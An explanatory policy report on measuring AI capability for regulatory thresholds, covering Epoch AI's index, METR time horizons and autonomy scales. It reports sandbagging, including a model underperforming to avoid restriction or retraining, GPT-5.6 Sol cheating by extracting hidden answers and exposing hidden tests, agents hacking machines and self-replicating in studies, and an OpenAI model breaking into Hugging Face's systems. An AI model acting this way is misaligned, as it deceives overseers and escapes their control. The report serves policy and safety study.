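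Nobody knows these values in advance, so the software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until they fit the observed scores as well as possible. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests in the current fit, which yields scores for 264 models. The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates. It gives each model a single score and a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability.

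Only differences on the scale have meaning, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues found that their version predicted scores well on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, explaining about 81% of the variation. But a single number still doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A cut-off of 165 would therefore flag only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software index.

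A high index score also does not guarantee competence at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Why a fixed index score drifts

A legal threshold of 158 index points would move in practice, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. If results from more models lowered the estimated difficulty of the hard test above from 150 to 147, Model C's score would fall from 160 to 157, and the model would drop out of scope without being retested.

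Such corrections are most likely for new tests. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests because few models do well on them at first. The index also depends on which tests it includes. When Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, the estimated rate of progress mostly fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. Epoch AI's list includes old and new versions of the same FrontierMath tests, which may give mathematics extra weight. The list still includes SWE-bench Verified, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed".

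Legislators could freeze the set of tests and all the fitted values, but a frozen index would saturate as a single test does. They could also define the threshold by a reference model. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so a score of 150 means "as capable as GPT-5" after every refit, though Epoch AI may revisit this choice. A refit could still move models near the threshold across it in either direction. The law would have to specify which edition of the index counts, and whether a model is in scope when its central estimate passes the threshold or only when its whole plausible range does.

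A trigger based on an index score would also have to name the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a score of 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival index with an unrelated scale. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, mostly from internal tests, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

### A line relative to the best model

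*Frontier AI Auditing* would cover general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks, rather than those above a fixed score. The Frontier Model Forum similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

In practice, the threshold is the best score from a year earlier. GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, so the threshold in September 2026 was roughly 150. GPT-6 Astra led that month with 166, so developers already know that the threshold in September 2027 will be roughly 166, unless refitting the index changes the scores. This gives them more notice than a moving compute threshold does, as long as the best models are public.

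The pace of progress determines how many models are covered. If the best score rises by 14 points in a year, a model 10 points behind the leader is in scope. If the best score rises by only 4 points, the same model is out of scope, even though it is no safer. The same thing can happen under a moving compute threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered and that an acceleration would have the opposite effect. Slow progress also gives rivals time to catch up, which would partly offset the drop in coverage.

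GPT-4 led the index for a record length of time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus, released a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.07 units higher on Ho and colleagues' original scale, about an eighth of an average year's progress. A threshold set at the best score from a year earlier would have covered little besides the very best models at that point. By late 2025 the frontier was moving faster, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, so the same rule would have covered all ten.

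*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that imperfect measures such as compute and revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why they are more common in regulation.

A threshold on a general index, whether absolute or relative, is unlikely to catch the dangerous specialist systems that a compute threshold can also miss. A model built only for biology may not have been tested on enough general benchmarks to get a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, and covering any model that crosses at least one. Epoch AI already publishes a separate index of cyber abilities, which includes models tested on too few general benchmarks for its main index. Each additional threshold adds false positives, but regulators with technical expertise could remove some of them by granting quick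 exemptions.

### Gaming a test

The same kinds of manipulation affect every measure that relies on testing, including task length and autonomy. Developers have reason to inflate scores they use in advertising, but they also have reason to keep a score just below a threshold that triggers burdensome duties.

A developer that wants a high score can train its model on tasks that resemble the test. Ho and colleagues looked for this by estimating models' abilities separately on nine benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores and ten for which they had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the result could be chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because an average over all developers doesn't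 show whether any particular one trained towards the tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train towards tests more aggressively. Inflated scores cause false positives under an absolute or a relative threshold, but they also raise a relative threshold for everyone else, so a dangerous rival could fall out of scope.

Developers can also choose which variant to submit. The same model may exist with more or less reasoning time, with or without safety training, and in versions saved at different stages of training. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack. Under a programme that relaxes the restrictions for vetted security defenders, it completed 92%. Because the difference comes from the safeguards rather than the model's skill, a regulator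 who wants to measure capability needs the least restricted variant. OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests the way the public version does, for several of its tests of dangerous abilities.

A model can look less capable than it is if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability with tools, prompts and computing budget. In one of OpenAI's assessments, Astra took 29 hours, with up to 64 helper agents, to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

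Whether a model reaches a capability threshold can depend on how testers count successes. The security firm Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. It would therefore meet a 75% threshold if one success per scenario were enough, but not if the threshold applied to the average. For misuse, counting scenarios solved at least once is usually more relevant, since an attacker can try again. Changes in testing methods can also affect scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified, so a newer score can be higher without the model being any better.

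Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, caused by either the developer or the model. A developer could train its model to do badly on anything resembling the test and restore the ability later. A model could also hold back on its own, for instance if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. OpenAI's tests show that a current model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, at least when instructed to.

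A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has the ability being tested, once testers have ruled out contamination and leaks. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the score may only reflect weak elicitation, a restricted variant or sandbagging. This is a reason to require developers to document their elicitation whenever they report a score below the threshold.

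### Countermeasures and their costs

Private tests protect against contamination because the questions never reach the public internet. In SRE-Bench, one of the tests OpenAI used for Astra, models must work out how 262 compiled programs function, all built from privately developed software. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, but calls this approach "resource-intensive". Outsiders also cannot check private tests for errors like those in SWE-bench Verified, and a developer that runs the test itself can still see the questions.

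Fresh tasks give only temporary protection, so their designers must keep replacing them. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, which changes what a 60% cut-off means unless someone recalibrates it. New tasks cost the most when they are long and testers also need to know how much time a person would take. In April 2026, the hardest tasks in the suite used by METR, an organisation that measures AI by task length, took people about 30 hours. Timothy B. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks would cost at least $400,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

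Outside testers reduce a developer's control over elicitation and the choice of variant, but they can also find less than the developer does. Irregular tested Astra in a closed environment without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff gave the model web access and many hours of running time, and it defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets may have differed in difficulty, but a regulator relying only on Irregular's test would have underestimated the model.

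Testers also depend on the companies they test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms, so a tester that publishes a damaging finding risks losing access to the next model. Developers also pay some testers, which can lead to rubber-stamping. Testing could instead be funded by insurers or an industry levy, although there is little evidence on how well either would work.

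There are also few testers. In January 2026 the paper estimated that a few hundred specialists worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. A workforce of 300 would provide about four people for each of the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expect to be above the European compute threshold by the end of 2026.

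## Task time horizon: how long a task an AI can complete

METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and policymakers took an interest because its unit needs little explanation. Few legislators could say what 158 points on an index or 60% on a test means outside the test. Anthropic once used tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint in its safety framework, and some campaigners have proposed halting AI development at a set horizon.

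### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. Since January 2026 it has used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. Fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, one of the hardest tasks, takes about 30 hours. Software can check the result of each task.

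METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how it measures the time tasks take humans. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. The ordinary average, five hours, would give more weight to the slower person.

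If nobody has been timed completing a task, a researcher estimates its length, as is usual for the longest tasks. When METR released the current suite, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

To test a model, METR's staff connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. They use language models and keyword searches to look for signs of cheating in the records of these runs. Human reviewers check the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

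METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans, rather than on how other models did. When the task length equals the horizon, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. Software finds the horizon and slope that make the model's results most likely. A task counts for less if the suite contains others like it, so a family of 16 similar tasks has the same total weight as four unrelated ones.

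The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. For 80%, the exponent must satisfy

slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

Suppose the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length. For an 80% success rate, the task must then be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which makes it about a fifth as long (2^(−2.3) ≈ 0.2). A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours. Real models vary around this ratio. The forum user tdko noted in August 2025 that METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 18%.

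METR gives each horizon a 95% interval. To calculate it, METR draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval shows how much the horizon might change with a different selection of similar tasks. It does not account for errors in the human completion times.

### Common misreadings

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working or how much work it can do. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. METR's long tasks are hard to split, such as debugging a complex system in which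 each repair exposes another fault.

An agent with a long horizon may also need human help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, whereas in a company someone often has to explain or correct the goal along the way.

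The human times used for comparison come from METR's contractors, who have never seen the code before, so an employee who knows the project would often finish sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore covers less than a day's work for such an employee.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the AI. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator worried about one ability therefore cannot assume that a model with a two-hour horizon will fail half its attempts at a dangerous two-hour task, because the model may solve that task every time.

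### The estimates and their revisions

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for selected models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
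| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours (6–98) | 12.0 hours (5.3–66) |

The first five revisions date from January 2026, when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. The Opus 4.6 revision corrects an error in the fitting software. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. Strong models succeed at most of the shorter tasks, so flattening their curves moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR's correction on 3 March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures in the table still include the error.

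By then the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not complete, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called it nearly saturated. Saturation widens the interval because, when a model solves even the hardest tasks, there are no failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated its horizon at above 16 hours, and warned that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

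METR's newest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The added tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but their lengths are estimates, so the results depend more on researchers' guesses about how long a person would need.

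METR's original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since been faster. On the current suite, the horizon doubles every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold on the older trend.

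### A trigger at 13 hours

Suppose a law in force at the start of 2026 had required a security audit for any model with a time horizon of at least 13 hours. Whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6 would have depended on details that legislators could easily leave out.

| What the law compares with 13 hours | Value for Opus 4.6 | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, as first published | 14.5 hours | Yes |
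| 50% horizon, after the correction | 12.0 hours | No |
| 80% horizon, after the correction | about 1.2 hours | No |
| Lower end of the 95% interval, after the correction | 5.3 hours | No |
| Upper end of the 95% interval, after the correction | 66 hours | Yes |
| 50% horizon on METR's private tasks only | 7.2 hours | No |

METR published the first estimate on 20 February and the correction on 3 March. The duty would have begun and then lapsed eleven days later, even though the model had not changed. A law could avoid this by making the first published figure final, but then a company would have to pay for an audit because of an acknowledged mistake.

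Changing the reliability level from 50% to 80% would delay the trigger by more than a year. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1.2 hours would have to double about three and a half times to reach 13 hours, which would take 15 months at 131 days per doubling. The right level depends on the harm. A success rate of 50% or even less may be enough for an attacker, whereas an employer replacing staff needs a much higher one. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks would distort it.

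A rule based on the upper end of the interval would be the most cautious. It would have covered Opus 4.5 on the old suite, where the upper end was 21.1 hours, but not on the new one, where it was 12.2 hours. A rule based on the lower end would give developers a reason to favour small test suites. Fewer tasks make the interval wider, which would usually reduce its lower end and could leave a strong model outside the rule.

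The private-task figure comes from a check for contamination. The instructions and solutions for about 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR excluded these tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

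The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR's standard method gives each model its own slope. In a test of different methods, a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours instead of 12. In a related experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% sooner. Under a 10-hour trigger, a developer could therefore escape the duty by making its model more reliable on easy tasks.

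### The same model in other kinds of work

METR has estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A law that sets a 13-hour threshold without naming the tasks therefore has no definite meaning.

AI time horizons are among the longest on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which an agent must re-create a complex program without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. A model would therefore have passed a 13-hour trigger based on such tasks by mid-2026. Mistakes are easy to find in these tasks because the agent can compare its program's behaviour with the original's while working. METR found agents much weaker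 where success depended on strategic judgement or on anticipating an opponent.

Estimated horizons are much shorter for everyday work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a projection of METR's horizon, based on scores on Epoch AI's index, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When the same models are compared on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

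The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam compares a projection with a measurement, and the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could have completed. The direction of the gap fits METR's own findings. METR's first paper on the subject found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *Notes* include a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, in which roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

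The November update tests judgement directly. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For some harms, clean tasks are still the right ones to measure. Someone attacking a computer system can usually tell whether the attack has worked, much as METR's software can check whether a task was completed, so a time horizon on cybersecurity tasks is quite informative about that danger. It is less informative about whether a model could replace an office worker or run a research programme, because people may disagree about whether that work is any good.

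### How well human time measures difficulty

A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' horizons rose through most of that easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so the rapid growth in horizons in those years may partly overstate the models' progress. The relation is close to linear for longer tasks, including those several hours long, where a policy trigger might be set.

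The human times also contain large errors. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although METR warns against relying on these numbers.

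Another correction, by contrast, raises horizons by 28–47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). It includes failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, even though a person who gives up after ten hours also provides evidence that a task is long. Every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another. Either correction, or a shift of that size, could move a model like Opus 4.6 across a 13-hour line.

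The growth rate of the time horizon is much more certain than the time horizon itself. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. The growth rate might still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which this analysis could not test. Since ratios are more reliable, a law could require a new audit whenever a model's horizon is, say, four times that of the last audited model on the same suite. Such a rule would still need a starting point, and both models would have to be available for testing.

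### Choosing the tasks and running the test

The choice of tasks can change the result considerably. METR says it updated its suite without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old. The update raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. A company whose legal duties depended on the estimate would have good reason to challenge individual tasks in court.

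Developers could also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier comparison depended on only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems. A company could buy similar tasks from a data supplier and train a model on them. If the model then solved one or two more of the test tasks, its measured horizon could lengthen considerably. AI companies already train heavily on such work because customers pay for it, so the measured horizon may rise faster than general ability even if no one tries to cheat.

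Models sometimes cheat on the tasks used to measure their time horizon. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on which runs METR counted as cheating and how it scored them. If cheating counts as failure, the trigger may miss a model whose ability to break into a test environment is itself a concern. Counting it as success would credit the model with long tasks it did not do.

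A model's measured time horizon can be too low because of its scaffold or token limit. On METR's old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes with the old scaffold and 164 minutes with the new one, though much of that difference could be chance. Three other models scored almost the same with both scaffolds on the new task suite. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long task fails it regardless of ability, so METR checks whether the limit was high enough. As with benchmarks, a developer could stay below a legal threshold by choosing a poor scaffold or a low token limit, or by making the model underperform deliberately (sandbagging). The longest tasks use the most tokens, so a low limit would reduce scores most at the task lengths that decide whether the trigger applies.

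An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, because its systems break down, tasks need repairs and people must review suspicious runs. METR doesn't test every model, and in May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It publishes results only for models that are already public, which is too late for a duty that should apply before release. When METR changes its task suite, it can't retest some older models because they are no longer available. This is partly why it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January.

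A government could solve part of this problem by paying for an evaluator and giving it a right of access. Like other outside testers, METR works largely on the companies' terms, and its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

### Planning ahead with the trend

The main advantages of time horizon are that anyone can understand its unit and that the same scale covers very weak and very strong models. Lee calculates that GPT-2 could handle two-second tasks and GPT-5 three-hour tasks, a 5,400-fold difference that no single percentage score could express.

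The steady trend also gives some warning. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Reaching 13 hours would take about 1.3 doublings, or roughly eight months on the long-run trend, five and a half at the pace since 2023, and under four at the pace since 2024. An agency could use this range to decide when to hire auditors.

The warning can still be too short. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in May, which was within the range Cotra had expected for December.

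Laws take longer to pass than that. In two years the horizon would grow about 13-fold on the long-run trend and almost 50-fold at the pace since 2023. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so a legislator who wanted a trigger to match the frontier two years later would have had to set it between 160 and 570 hours, or four to fourteen weeks of full-time work. To apply it, an evaluator would need many tasks of that length, but METR had human completion times for only five tasks longer than one working day.

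## Autonomy: what an AI can do without human help

"Autonomy" has three meanings in AI policy. The first is unaided ability, which means a system can finish a task without a person's help. METR's time horizons already measure this, because METR gives a model no help once a task has started. The second is permission, which is what a system's developer and users let it do without asking. The third is self-sufficiency, which is a system's ability to keep itself running by obtaining money and computers and making copies of itself.

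A system can have one of these without the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a program that runs calculations in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. It has wide permission to act but very little ability. A far more capable agent may have to ask before every action.

### Scales, and what testers can measure before release

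Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions a model's level of autonomy but provides no scale for it. Feng and colleagues grade an AI agent by the role it leaves to the user, and illustrate each level with a request for a research report.

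| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and writes summaries on request, while the user plans the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone and stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
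| 5 | Observer | Works alone, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

A developer can build the same capable agent at any of these levels, so the scale mainly describes permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses one five-level scale for capability and another for permission, and an agent's capability sets the upper limit on its permission. An advanced coding agent might reach level 4 for capability because it can plan and carry out open-ended work from a goal. Its owner could still limit it to level 3 for permission, where a person supervises and the agent needs either approval or a way to undo or contain what it does.

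Unaided ability is the easiest of the three to measure before release, because testers can give the agent a task and no help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks of this kind. Feng and colleagues propose a more detailed test, in which the agent first works alone. If it misses the pass mark, testers repeat the task with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass. It also depends on how hard the tasks are, since an agent that can do easy work alone may need a collaborator for hard work.

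Permission is harder to determine in advance. Testers can check a product's default settings, but customers may change them later. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent got a new tool or working environment, so a regulator would have to keep checking after release.

Testers can only partly measure self-sufficiency, because a complete test would require releasing a self-copying system onto the internet to see whether anyone could stop it.

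### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself. Its RepliBench suite has 20 evaluations, with tasks such as passing a bank-style identity check and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 evaluations, which cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping it there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computers but struggled with the later stages.

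These scores overstate how close the models were to copying themselves in practice. AISI's tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4).

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given one initial instruction could break into another computer, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

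| Model | Release | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 33% |

If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate would drop to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for a threshold meant to measure skill rather than safeguards. The Claude and GPT models copied the parameters of an open-weight model because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

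Every target had a deliberately simple weakness and no further defences, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected networks. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI spreading on its own than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so they measured whether models can copy themselves, not whether they tend to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests the tendency by giving agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running, and watching whether they copy themselves. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in an experiment of this type tried to copy themselves. Copying is only part of self-sufficiency, so *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades a model separately on whether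 it can replicate and whether its copies persist.

AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety frameworks even as these scores rose. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics in 2025, so it no longer holds up a release there. OpenAI's reason was that nobody yet understood well enough how replication would lead to severe harm.

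### Long tasks with help, short tasks without

Suppose an agent rewrites a company's payroll software, a job that would take a programmer two weeks. An engineer reviews its work every hour, corrects misunderstandings and decides what it should do next. The task is long, but the agent never works alone for more than an hour. Its success is no evidence that it could do the job without help, and the engineer would probably catch a harmful mistake at the next review.

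Suppose a hospital gives an agent full access to its patient records and asks it to free up storage. The agent misreads the request and deletes the records along with their backups. An administrator could do the same in five minutes, so a time-horizon threshold set in hours would not cover the task. GPT-4 already had a time horizon of about five minutes in 2023. The danger comes from the agent's permissions, and the hospital could have prevented the loss by requiring approval for anything it could not undo. Zheng and colleagues similarly treat a coding agent's changes to a code archive as reversible, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant.

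### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety document, sets a threshold for unaided ability that a model has since crossed. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

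On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

Another event makes it harder to tell what the threshold achieved. A different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the general slowdown to both events. The threshold's effect is clearer in the monitoring, which OpenAI extended after 7 August to every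 use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI also had to find out whether Astra needed human help. Its security experts watched the model attack real products in a laboratory. In this kind of research, an expert normally suggests where to look and steers the agent away from dead ends. OpenAI barred both and let its experts supervise only for safety and to check the results.

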